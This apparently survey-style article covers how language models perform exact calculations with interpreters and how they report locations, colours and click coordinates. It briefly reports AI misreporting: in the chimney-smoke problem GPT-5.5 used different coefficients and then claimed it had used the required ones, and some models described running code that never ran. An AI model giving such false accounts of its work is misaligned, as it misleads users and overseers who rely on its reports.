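The choice of programming language seems to matter less. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B on the same 1,353 word problems with solutions in prose, in Python or in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. As problems required more operations, Python and Lean solutions stayed much more accurate than prose ones, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from each other.

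Stronger models may gain little from writing programs. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science for *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of them by writing programs. For models that could write working code, accuracy with programs and accuracy with direct answers differed by no more than about three percentage points. But the test accepted any answer within 5% of the correct value, so it doesn't measure how much an interpreter helps when the answer must be exact.

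That difference can be large for operations beyond multiplication. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5, working without tools at its maximum reasoning setting, got the first 15 significant digits right for 97.8% of products but only 46.8% of powers and 34.4% of standard deviations. One line of Python can compute any of these, though it may need a high-precision number format to get all 15 digits right. GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, but newer ones still got some of Mohsenvand's longest sums wrong.

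Some equations can't be solved by a single formula. In Kepler's equation, which gives a satellite's position, the unknown E appears both on its own and inside a sine. For one orbit the equation is E − 0.6 × sin E = 0.6. Newton's method starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it, using the slope of the curve to estimate where the equation holds. Starting from 0.6, it gives 1.271, 1.152 and then 1.147, which is correct to three decimal places.

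*Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 problems of this kind. When the models had to answer directly, their average error was 77% to 124% of the correct value, depending on the model. When they wrote the equation and a starting guess, and Newton's method computed the solution, the average error was 23% to 30%.

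This overstates the general benefit. About 95% of the improvement came from 16 problems about diode circuits, while errors in thermodynamics did not fall at all. The solver also stopped when it came close to the known correct answer, which a real user would not have. The remaining errors came partly from equations the models had set up wrongly.

### Seven columns on a page

Page layout shows where exact calculation ends and a choice begins. A designer wants seven equal columns on a page 1,440 pixels wide, with a margin of 80 pixels on each side and gaps of 24 pixels between columns. The calculation goes as follows:

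1. The two margins take 160 pixels, which leaves 1,280.
2. Seven columns have six gaps between them. These take 144 pixels, which leaves 1,136.
3. Each column is 1,136 / 7 = 162.29 pixels wide.
4. Each column starts 162.29 + 24 = 186.29 pixels after the previous one. The fifth is four such steps from the left margin, so it starts at 80 + 4 × 186.2857 = 825.14.

In Python this takes two lines:

```
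width = (1440 - 2 * 80 - 6 * 24) / 7
fifth = 80 + 4 * (width + 24)
```

If the columns must start and end on whole pixels, someone has to choose a rounding rule. Rounding every width down to 162 uses 1,134 pixels and leaves two over, while rounding up to 163 needs 1,141, five more than the page has. The table compares three rules that fit.

| Rule | Columns 163 pixels wide | Fifth column starts at | Last column ends at |
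|---|---|---|---|
| Make every column 162 pixels wide | None | 824 | 1,358 |
| Give the spare pixels to the first two columns | First and second | 826 | 1,360 |
| Round each column's edges to the nearest pixel | Second and sixth | 825 | 1,360 |

The first rule keeps the columns equal but makes the right margin two pixels too wide. The other two keep the margin but make two columns wider than the rest. The interpreter can apply any of these rules, but the right one depends on what the designer cares about. If the user doesn't specify a rule, the model has to choose one and use it throughout. Otherwise, a heading could be placed at 825 above a column that starts at 826, which would be visibly out of line on some screens.

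Even "round to the nearest pixel" is ambiguous when a value lies exactly halfway between two pixels. Python's built-in rounding function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so both 1.5 and 2.5 become 2. The rule most people learn at school rounds 2.5 up to 3.

### Wrong formulas and misread inputs

Mohsenvand proves that if every calculation is exact, a wrong final answer must come from a wrong operation, a wrong input or a wrong way of combining the results. In the layout example, a common slip would be to count seven gaps instead of six. The program would then give a column width of 158.86 pixels and start the fifth column at 811.43. It would run without an error message, and the output would not look suspicious.

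Medical calculations show how much can depend on having the right formula and values. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) tested models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on calculations from patients' notes. When the models had to recall the formula, find the values in the note and do the arithmetic, they got 20% to 34% right. They got 29% to 56% right when given the correct values but no formula, and 72% to 91% when given both, still doing the arithmetic themselves. In the first two conditions the models saw only the beginning of the note, which probably widened the gap between those conditions and the third. When the models had both the formula and the values, using a program for the arithmetic brought a reliable further gain only for the larger model.

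Stronger models also choose wrong formulas. Ran and colleagues changed one condition in problems that a model could solve, so that the usual method no longer applied. The weakest of nine model configurations failed 36% of the altered problems and the strongest failed 3%. Several models gave the exact wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from the usual method.

Every model failed one problem about smoke from a chimney. The problem required a particular set of coefficients for how smoke spreads. GPT-5.5 used a different set in its program, then wrote that it had used the required one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the air on an overcast night as stable because night air usually is, but clouds keep the ground from cooling and make the air neutral. Python calculated correctly with the coefficients each model chose.

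Some developers have the model check its inputs before it answers. A prompt in *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) includes the calculator's result and instructions to check whether the model used the correct numbers from the source text and completed every step. If not, the model has to send a corrected calculation. Because the model is checking its own work, it may misread the same number again.

### Deciding when to call a tool

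Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution on long sums. It was the only model whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew to 100 digits. They traced its remaining errors to sums for which it didn't call the tool and results that it copied wrongly.

Whether a model needs a calculator depends on the model as well as the problem. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models attempt 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each without tools. They counted a calculator as necessary for a problem if the model got any of the ten attempts wrong. Then they offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it. The percentages in the table are shares of all 4,000 problems.

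| Model | Needed the calculator but didn't call it | Called it without needing it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% |

The last three models skipped the calculator on 70% to 75% of the problems where they needed it. Probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, could often detect from a model's internal state whether it needed help. Most mismatches arose between this signal and the decision to call the calculator, so the models often failed to act on information they already had.

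Larger models also misjudge when they need a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models performed when they could not use a calculator, had to use it or could choose. On GSM-Hard, GPT-5.5 skipped many calculator calls that would have helped. On squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, the calculator corrected 656 of Mistral Small 3.1's 1,000 answers, but when the model could choose, it skipped the calculator on 305 of those 656.

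Developers can influence the decision to call a tool through the prompt. One prompt in *When Tools Lie* (2026) includes an instruction to use tools "rather than doing arithmetic or algebra by hand". But prompts that discourage calls reduce them on hard tasks as well as easy ones, according to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026). Reasoning before the call also made some models perform worse. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid request.

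Training can work better than prompting. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good tool use, but it tends to repeat the patterns in those examples even where they don't fit. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many solutions, and the training rewards successful ones. This lets it develop more flexible habits, such as calling a tool only when a problem is hard.

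A separate program can also decide when a model should call a tool. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would fail without one. On GSM-Hard, the classifier cut Gemma 3 27B's calls from 94% of problems to 29% and raised its accuracy from 56% to 59%. For Mistral Small 3.1, it increased the calls, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%.

Leading models also called a tool about 20% of the time when none of the available tools was relevant, according to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026).

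Models occasionally report calculations that never took place. Ran and colleagues found ten replies that described running code when no code had run. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a family of older models adapted for climate science, and two from Qwen3.6-27B. They found none from frontier models, although their search covered only certain phrases in the replies. Developers can reliably detect these false reports by checking the interpreter's record of what it ran.

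### Results that don't reach the answer

After the tool returns a correct result, the model still has to use it in the answer. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model was asked for the squared distance from the origin to the closest point on the curve y = x²/2 − 9. At x = 4, y = −1, so the squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17, and no other point is closer. The model's program returned 17, but the model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and answered 18.

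Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and test examined. All the models were open and trained to use Python while they reason. In 40% to 60% of their wrong answers, the program's result contradicted the model's reasoning, and in more than half of these conflicts the model kept its own conclusion.

Always accepting the program's result would not be safe either, because the program may contain the wrong formula. Xu and colleagues measure confidence by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to its program's tokens. A few very unlikely tokens lower this mean sharply. If it is above a threshold, the software prompts the model to accept the result. Otherwise, it prompts the model to reconsider both its reasoning and its code. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

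Llama 3.2 3B did badly even when it had to use the calculator. In tests by Wu and colleagues, using the calculator turned 219 of the model's correct GSM-Hard answers into wrong ones and corrected only 10. The model got none of the 1,000 squares right with or without the calculator. The calculator worked properly, so the model must have sent it the wrong expression or mishandled the result.

Software can prevent copying errors by inserting the result directly. A layout program, for example, can write the column positions into the page file, so the model never has to repeat them.

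### Floating-point error

Interpreters usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which use base 2 and hold the equivalent of about 16 significant decimal digits. 1/10 has no exact form in base 2, just as 1/3 has none in decimal, so Python calculates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004.

An error this small makes no visible difference to a column that starts at 825.14, but it matters when a value lies on the boundary between two results. Python stores 2.675 as a number slightly below 2.675, so rounding it to two decimal places gives 2.67 instead of 2.68, which is a wrong amount on an invoice.

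Large whole numbers lose digits if a language stores them in this format. The exact product of 987,654,321 and 123,456,789 is 121,932,631,112,635,269, but the nearest floating-point number ends in 264. The same kind of rounding affected the reference answer in sanand0's multiplication test. Python stores whole numbers exactly, and it has separate types that do the same for decimals such as 2.675 and fractions such as 1136/7. The model has to choose the right type when it writes the program.

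### What a call costs

A calculator that runs on the same computer as the model uses almost no computing power, but the model must write extra tokens to request the calculation, then wait for the software to run it before resuming. For 12 × 7, this takes longer than writing 84.

The number of tokens depends heavily on the model. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen and a Gemma model each wrote programs for 1,200 tasks that involved combining data from many records. Both got every answer right, but Qwen wrote about 1,260 tokens per task and Gemma about 209. A method without programs needed about two tokens per task and got 91% of answers right with Qwen and 99% with Gemma.

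For long calculations, programs usually save tokens. In the tests by Ran and colleagues, direct answers took about 1.5 times as many tokens as programs over a full run. On three problems, the written working made the replies exceed the length limit. The longest of the three, with 11 parts, took fewer than 40 lines of Python. The saving is greatest for very long numbers. Several open models ran out of tokens on 20-digit multiplications, each of which fits on one line of Python.

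## Naming a location or a colour in words and in numbers

A program can calculate where the fifth column of a page starts from other numbers, but a model has to find the position of a microwave in a photograph from the image itself. The model must then express that position in some form, such as the words "middle right" or a pair of coordinates, and the choice of form can matter more than which model is used.

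Frontera Del Valle measured this effect in September 2026 by keeping the image, the question and the possible answers the same and changing only how the answers were described.

### Nine positions in three forms

The main test used 200 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. A three-by-three grid divided each photograph, and the model had to identify which cell contained a certain object. Each photograph contained only one object of that kind, and its centre lay well inside its cell, so there were no borderline cases.

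One photograph, 640 pixels wide and 426 high, shows a microwave. The prompt listed nine numbered positions in one of three forms, and the model had to reply with the number of the correct position.

| Option | English name | Normalised coordinates | Pixel coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre | (500, 500) | (320, 213) |
| 2 | bottom right | (833, 833) | (533, 355) |
| 3 | middle left | (166, 500) | (106, 213) |
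| 4 | top right | (833, 167) | (533, 71) |
| 5 | top centre | (500, 167) | (320, 71) |
| 6 | middle right | (833, 500) | (533, 213) |
| 7 | bottom centre | (500, 833) | (320, 355) |
| 8 | top left | (166, 167) | (106, 71) |
| 9 | bottom left | (166, 833) | (106, 355) |

The right answer is option 6 in all three forms. Both prompts with coordinates explained the axes. The normalised prompt also gave the scale's range, 0 to 999, and the pixel prompt gave the size of the image. The model only had to recognise the right coordinate, not write it.

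Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, chose correctly 68.5% of the time with English names, 59.5% with normalised coordinates and 20.0% with pixel coordinates. Guessing would give 11.1%. The gap between names and pixels was about the same for small and large objects. On a finer grid of sixteen cells, the model got 26.0% right with names and 7.5% with pixels, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. Prompt length doesn't explain the difference. In a similar test with coloured squares, the normalised prompt was four tokens longer than the pixel prompt, and its accuracy was 15.8 points higher.

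Frontera Del Valle also reversed the question, giving the model a position and asking which of six objects was there. Accuracy was 96.0% when the position was named in English and 92.5% when it was given in pixels. The 3.5-point difference could be due to chance. The paper concludes that using coordinates lowers accuracy substantially when the model must give them as answers, but hardly at all when they are part of the question.

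The photographs are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. For the microwave, the six choices were a fork, a kite, a bottle, a microwave, a baseball glove and a doughnut. A model that sees a microwave and none of the others can answer without using the position. The test with coloured squares is stricter, because each image contained four squares and the model needed the position to pick one. In that test, pixel coordinates in the question lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 76.7%. They still lowered it more as answers, from 70.8% to 42.5%.

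### The wrong-name test

Writing the location's English name after each pair of pixel coordinates, as in "(533, 213) [middle right]", raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 20.0% to 39.0%. The names might have helped the model interpret the coordinates, or the model might have used only the names.

To find out which, Frontera Del Valle shuffled the names so that each one stood beside the wrong coordinates. Option 2 became (533, 355) [top right], for example, although that point is at the bottom right. In the microwave question, a model that reads the coordinates still chooses option 6, while a model that reads the names chooses whichever option now has "middle right" beside it. The paper calls the resulting measure readership:

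readership = share of answers that follow the coordinates / share expected from guessing

A readership of 1 means that the model followed the coordinates no more often than it would by guessing. With pixel coordinates, Qwen3-VL-4B followed them in 16.0% of cases, compared with 11.1% for guessing, which gives a readership of 16.0 / 11.1 = 1.44. It followed the misplaced name in 25.0% of cases and neither in 59.0%. With normalised coordinates, it followed the coordinates in 45.0% of cases and the name in only 14.0%, for a readership of 4.05. The model can use normalised coordinates even when a word contradicts them, but it makes little use of pixel coordinates.

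Adding pixel coordinates also seems to hurt performance. The score was 68.5% with correct names alone and 39.0% when the same names appeared beside pixel coordinates.

Readership was a poor guide to accuracy. Before testing two more forms, Frontera Del Valle recorded the prediction that forms with higher readership would have higher accuracy. Grid references such as A1 had a readership of 1.26 and percentages 1.30, both lower than pixels, so both should have scored below pixels' 20.0%. Instead, grid references scored 31.0% and percentages 23.0%, even though percentages had the higher readership of the two. The paper's explanation is that readership depends on how strongly the competing name influences the model as well as on how usable the coordinates are. The test can show that a model uses a form of description, but not how accurate the model will be with it.

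### Colours as words and as angles

In the colour experiments, the model had to say which of six colours was at a given place in an image of four coloured squares on a grey background. The colours came from a circle in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. All had the same lightness, so a single number, the hue angle, specified each one. On this circle, Qwen3-VL-4B's green is at about 145° and its blue at 245°.

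| Description of the six choices | Correct answers, Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|
| Colour words | 84.4% |
| Colour words in a numbered list | 83.8% |
| Hue angles, each with its colour word | 77.5% |
| Hue angles, with a legend given once | 53.8% |
| Hue angles alone | 21.8% |
| Guessing | 16.7% |

The model replied with a word in the first row and with a digit in the second. The scores are nearly the same, so having to write a digit isn't the problem. The legend gave the model the angle for each word, such as 145 for green. A model that recognises a green square only has to look up green in the legend and find 145 among the choices, yet accuracy was about 30 points lower than with words.

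The score for angles alone reveals less about the model. Without a legend, the prompt doesn't specify where on the circle the angles start, so even a person with perfect colour vision would have to guess. The paper treats this as an extreme case that no real benchmark uses.

A test that put the wrong colour words beside the angles explains the third row, because it showed that Qwen3-VL-4B had been using the words all along. The model followed the word in 75.1% of cases and the correct angle in 5.1%, less than a third of the rate expected from guessing.

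Two other open models also scored lower with hue angles and a legend than with words, Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 23.9 points and InternVL3-2B by 19.7. An older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, showed no significant drop.

### Different models, different colour words

Models differ in how they use colour words. Before the colour test, Frontera Del Valle showed each model squares in hues spaced 5° apart around the whole circle and asked it to name the colour. Each hue appeared three times, at different sizes and places, and counted only if the model used the same word every time. The angles below are the midpoints of the ranges that each model named consistently.

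| Model | Consistent colour names |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | pink 5°, orange 50°, yellow 95°, green 145°, blue 245°, purple 310° |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | orange 55°, yellow 100°, green 140°, teal 185°, blue 245°, pink 340° |
| InternVL3-2B | pink 30°, yellow 100°, green 145°, cyan 205°, blue 255°, purple 310° |
| SmolVLM-2B | red 30°, yellow 105°, green 145°, cyan 205°, blue 260°, purple 315° |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | pink 40°, green 145°, blue 235°, purple 310° |

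Only green is in nearly the same place for all five models. SmolVLM labels the colour at 30° red, while InternVL3 labels it pink. Qwen3-VL-4B does not consistently label any colour on this circle red. It labels (238, 146, 146) pink, which is reasonable for such a pale shade, but a test whose answer key lists that colour as red would mark the model wrong.

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of colours in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*. They showed 957 plain colour samples to open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked each model to name every sample 100 times. The models shared 21 colour names, which made up 67.7% of all answers. These names made up over 88% of the answers from GLM4.1V and MiniCPM-V 4.5, but only about half of those from Qwen2.5 and JanusPro. Many of the other names added a modifier to a common name, such as "light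 blue" for shades that GLM4.1V called "blue".

Models that used more colour names often used them less consistently. GLM4.1V had 24 names that it gave to at least one sample in all 100 attempts, while Qwen2.5 had two. The models also did worse on less typical colours. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that the models agreed with people on 83% to 100% of strong, typical colours. On a fuller set that included pale and in-between shades, the models agreed with a mathematical model of human colour naming on only 64% to 82%.

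A word such as "blue" therefore covers a range of colours, and the range depends on the model. The word is enough to describe a car, but matching a brand colour requires a numerical value such as a hex code.

### Pixels or a fixed scale

The models' ranking on the location test depends on the form of the answers. The table gives the share of the 200 photographs that each model got right.

| Model | English names | Normalised coordinates | Pixel coordinates |
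|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Flash | 94.5% | 94.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 22.0% | 34.0% |

The two Qwen models score equally with English names for locations. The older Qwen2.5-VL leads by 39 points with pixel coordinates, and the newer Qwen3-VL leads by 54.5 points with normalised coordinates.

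Frontera Del Valle points out that each model leads in the coordinate system its developers trained it on. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL with coordinates based on the actual size of the input image. For the next generation, it switched to a scale from 0 to 1000 because, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a fixed scale works better for images of different sizes and shapes and makes the coordinates easier to use afterwards.

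Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.0%, below the 11.1% expected from guessing, so its errors were systematic. Frontera Del Valle first checked whether the model was flipping, rotating or shifting the grid, but none of these explained the errors. The next hypothesis was that the model treats normalised coordinates as pixel coordinates.

In the microwave question, suppose the microwave's centre is at pixel (533, 213). The correct normalised option is (833, 500), but read as pixels this lies outside the 640 by 426 image. The closest option is then (500, 167), about 57 pixels away, so the model would choose option 5, top centre. On 53.0% of the photographs, Qwen2.5-VL chose the option that this misreading predicts, compared with 11.8% expected from its general preferences among the options. That option was correct only 2.5% of the time, which explains why the score fell below guessing.

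Qwen3-VL-4B made the opposite mistake less often. If it reads pixel numbers as positions on the 0 to 1000 scale, it should choose the pixel option closest to (833, 500) for the microwave, which is (533, 355), bottom right. It chose the option predicted this way on 28.0% of the photographs, against 11.4% expected. InternVL3-2B showed no sign of either mistake, so something else must explain its low scores. Frontera Del Valle devised the test after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, but a rate of 53.0% against 11.8% is very unlikely to be chance.

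Other model families use other conventions. According to *LookAnything* (2026), a study of models that work out where people in a picture are looking, Qwen3-VL, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash all give x first, but the first two use a scale from 0 to 1000 and DeepSeek uses 0 to 999. Gemini models use 0 to 1000 with y first. A Gemini answer of [500, 833] therefore means middle right, but software that expects x first would place it at the bottom centre. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* follows Gemini's order, scaling the first and third numbers of each box by the image's height and the other two by its width.

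Correcting a mismatch in coordinate scale can raise a model's score several times over and still leave most of the errors. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) tested models on 9,630 questions that asked for boxes around regions in medical images without specifying a coordinate system. The score was the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 2.6% when the researchers read its answers as pixels and 13.3% when they read the same answers on the 0 to 1000 scale. Models trained for the task scored 73% to 77%, so most of Qwen3.5's failure had some other cause.

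### Gemini, GPT-4o and newer models

Frontera Del Valle ran the location test on the Gemini Flash model that Google was offering on September 20, 2026. The model had no significant loss with normalised coordinates, which Gemini uses by default. With pixel coordinates it lost 15.5 points, or 11.1 points when unreadable replies were excluded. The test for misread coordinate systems found no evidence of misreading by Gemini, so the cause of the loss with pixels is unknown.

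GPT-4o scored 5 points lower with pixels than with names, too small a difference to rule out chance. But this model dates from 2024, and its score with names was only 39.0%, so it could not fall as far as Gemini's. Its score also fell to 22.0% with normalised coordinates, so the answer format probably matters for GPT-4o too. The experiment included no Claude model and no newer GPT.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from the single-dot test by Shi and colleagues. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 did well both in pixels and on the 0 to 1000 scale, so all four can use either system when the image is simple. They were less consistent on more complex images. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.8 switched between the two systems from one image to the next. Gemini 4 mixed them on floor plans, as it had on architectural drawings. Asking it for the 0 to 1000 scale instead of pixels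 raised the share of symbols it found from 35% to 50%. Shi and colleagues conclude that newer models recognise objects better but do not report coordinates more reliably.

### Is the failure in seeing or in reporting?

Frontera Del Valle argues that a model's apparent visual limits can come from the answer format. This is convincing for Qwen3-VL-4B. On many photographs the model could pick a phrase such as "middle right" but not coordinates such as (533, 213), so it must have roughly located the object.

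Some of the paper's own mistakes support the argument. Five times, a model appeared to score at or near chance because the scoring software expected a different kind of answer. SmolVLM wrote "Green" with a capital letter and a space in front, while the software looked for "green". In the first run of a frontier model, all ten replies were empty because the model used all eight of its allowed tokens on reasoning before answering.

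Evidence from inside other models also suggests that positions get lost between processing the image and writing the answer. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), three models often failed to list the coordinates of objects in an image. Probes could read those coordinates from the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image, but did less well on the language layers that write the answer. A probe can detect information even if the model cannot use it.

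Frontier models can also miscount shapes they have listed correctly. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked models to list every shape in crowded synthetic images and give the number of each kind. For one image, GPT-6.1 correctly listed all 173 shapes with their coordinates, then gave counts that added up to 188. It produced a perfect list for 20 of 50 images but gave wrong counts for 19 of those 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 39 perfect lists and gave wrong counts every time. Counting the list entries with ordinary software removed 71% to 84% of the counting error.

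In other cases, models make mistakes even when they only have to choose between true and false, so the format clearly isn't to blame. Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash computer-generated scenes with statements to judge, including one that a pink cube could pass between a cylinder and a sphere. In the image, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, but the cube is much closer to the camera. In the scene, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so it fits. All three models wrongly answered false. When they were given a map of the scene from above, all three got it right.

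Across all difficulty levels, these models judged 76% to 86% of the statements correctly from the images. On the medium level, they judged 99% to 100% correctly when given the objects' coordinates on the ground and a definition of each relation. They could reason from coordinates but could not reliably work out the layout from the picture.

A model that correctly answers "middle right" in the location test may still be far from able to give the position to within a few pixels, since each of the nine cells in the microwave photograph is about 213 by 142 pixels. The test also used only one set of photographs and one wording for each form. Frontera Del Valle did not try a longer explanation of the coordinates, which might have narrowed the gap.

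When the problem is the coordinate system, the model can answer in the system it was trained on, and ordinary software can convert the result. Screenshots may need a further conversion, because software may resize the image before the model receives it.

### Drawing the answer

A model that generates images can mark a place instead of writing its coordinates. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Show, Don't Tell*, built a system for scoring such answers. The prompt specifies how to mark the answer, for instance with a point or a coloured region. In most tasks, fixed rules then convert the mark into the kind of answer the original test requires.

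On 470 spatial problems of 14 kinds, people scored 87.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% with written answers, and OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 2 scored 54.5% with drawn ones. GPT Image 2 solved 71 problems that GPT-5.4 missed, and GPT-5.4 solved 96 that GPT Image 2 missed. Drawing may have helped with some of the 71, but two different models would solve somewhat different problems even if both answered in the same form.

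A fairer comparison uses SenseNova-Vision-7B, which can answer in writing or by drawing. Overall, it scored 46.8% when writing and 32.7% when drawing, but drawing raised its score by 50 points on judging which objects are closer. Wang and colleagues suggest that drawing helps when the answer is visible, such as a map of distances, and that writing is better for counting or comparing sizes. Across all the image generators, 88% of the failed drawings were readable but wrong, so a more natural format did not prevent most of the errors.

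A drawing can also give much more detail than a pair of coordinates. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, an image generator trained to paint over the objects a user names. When asked to give each piece of garlic in a photograph its own colour, it produces an image from which software can read the outline of every piece.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*, keep the marks inside the model. Their method, SelfMark, works in three steps, shown here for counting:

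1. The model looks at every visual token and predicts how many of the objects lie in each part of its block. Because it divides the blocks into smaller cells, it can place a mark more precisely than the grid of tokens.
2. A small network converts these predictions into the internal signals that red dots at those places would produce if someone had drawn them on a blank image.
3. The model reads these signals together with the original image and writes the count.

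The same method can mark a route through a maze or trace a line. When the researchers removed the marks, performance fell to about that of a model without the method. When they replaced the model's own marks with correct ones, it solved 99.1% of the route-planning problems and 99.8% of the line-tracing problems. The model could read the marks almost perfectly, so most of its remaining errors on those tasks came from putting marks in the wrong places.

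## Clicking the right pixel on a screenshot

Some models operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. To click a button, such a model usually has to give the button's position as pixel coordinates. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could do this, and *Developing a computer use model* states that "training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical". Without this skill the model had trouble giving mouse commands, which the company compared to language models' trouble counting the A's in "banana".

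The training covered only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, but Claude quickly learned to use others. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The next-best model of the same kind scored 7.7%, and people generally score 70% to 75%.

Models have become much better at clicking the right pixel since 2024. But a coordinate that is correct on the screenshot can still produce a wrong click, because the screenshot the model receives is often smaller than the screen.

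### From the screen to the screenshot and back

With the current version of Claude's tool, which Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes, a click goes as follows:

1. The model requests a screenshot.
2. The developer's software captures the screen, shrinks the image if it is too large, and returns it.
3. The model requests a left click and gives a position in the pixels of that image, such as (640, 355).
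4. The software converts this into a position on the real screen, moves the mouse there and clicks.
5. The model looks at a new screenshot to see what happened.

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. If the software sends the screenshot at 1,280 by 720, every length shrinks to a third, and the checkbox is about 5 pixels wide. It then covers less than 4% of the area of one of Claude's 28-pixel blocks.

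Suppose the model replies (640, 355). The software multiplies both numbers by 3:

- x = 640 × 3 = 1920
- y = 355 × 3 = 1065

If (1920, 1065) is the centre of the checkbox, the click works. The multiplication is exact, but it also triples any error in the model's coordinates, and the checkbox extends only 8 pixels from its centre in each direction. An error of 2 pixels would have become 6 and still hit the box, but if the model had written 643 instead of 640, the click would have landed at 1929, which is 9 pixels from the centre and just outside the box.

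If the software skips the multiplication, it clicks at (640, 355) on the real screen, 1,280 pixels too far left and 710 too high. The error is smaller for targets nearer the top left corner. A button at (90, 60) appears at (30, 20) in the screenshot, so the click misses by only 60 and 40 pixels. The mistake is fairly easy to recognise because the click is always too close to that corner.

Apple's high-resolution displays need a second conversion, because their screenshots often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse's coordinate system has units. For example, a screen 1,512 units wide gives a screenshot 3,024 pixels wide. If the software shrinks this to 1,330 pixels and the model replies x = 665, the position in the original screenshot is 665 × 3024 / 1330 = 1512. Halving this gives the mouse coordinate, 756, which is the middle of the screen. Without the halving, the mouse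 would go to the right-hand edge.

### When the service shrinks the image

A developer who sends a full-size image may not notice that the service shrinks it before the model processes it. The model then gives coordinates for the smaller image rather than the original.

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives two image limits for models on its standard tier. No side of an image may be longer than 1,568 pixels, and the image may use at most 1,568 visual tokens. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels meets the first limit but not the second, because it needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 visual tokens. The service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels, which needs 33 × 47 = 1,551 tokens. Anthropic says that overlooking the token limit is the most common cause of misaligned coordinates.

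If Claude places the corner of a table at (462, 653.5) on the smaller page, its position on the original is:

- x = 462 × 1075 / 924 = 537.5
- y = 653.5 × 1520 / 1307 = 760

Software that used Claude's numbers directly would put the corner 75.5 pixels too far left and 106.5 too high.

The image also has to divide evenly into blocks of 28 pixels. The width of 924 is exactly 33 blocks, but the height of 1,307 is not a whole number of blocks, so the service adds a blank strip of 9 pixels at the bottom to make it 1,316. The model receives this taller image, but the page still ends at 1,307. A conversion that used 1,316 would count the strip as part of the page. It would put the corner of the table at 653.5 × 1520 / 1316 = 754.8, about 5 pixels too high, and a line at the bottom of the page 10 pixels too high. The service pads only the bottom and right, so the top left corner stays at (0, 0) and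 no other correction is necessary.

Guessing the size of the shrunken image can also put a click in the wrong place. The service reduces a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 1,456 by 819. A developer who knew only about the limit on the longest side would expect 1,568 by 882, but an image of that size needs 56 × 32 = 1,792 visual tokens, more than the service allows. A target in the middle of the screen, at x = 960, is at x = 728 in the shrunken image. Converting back with a width of 1,568 gives 728 × 1920 / 1568 = 891, which is 69 pixels too far left.

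Models on Anthropic's high-resolution tier accept up to 4,784 visual tokens, so the same screenshot reaches them at full size and needs no conversion. Code that works with one model can therefore click in the wrong place with another.

The safest remedy is for developers to shrink the image in their own software, so that they know its exact size. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's computer-use tool rejects oversized screenshots with an error message. Anthropic still shrinks oversized images in ordinary requests by default, but developers can choose to get an error instead.

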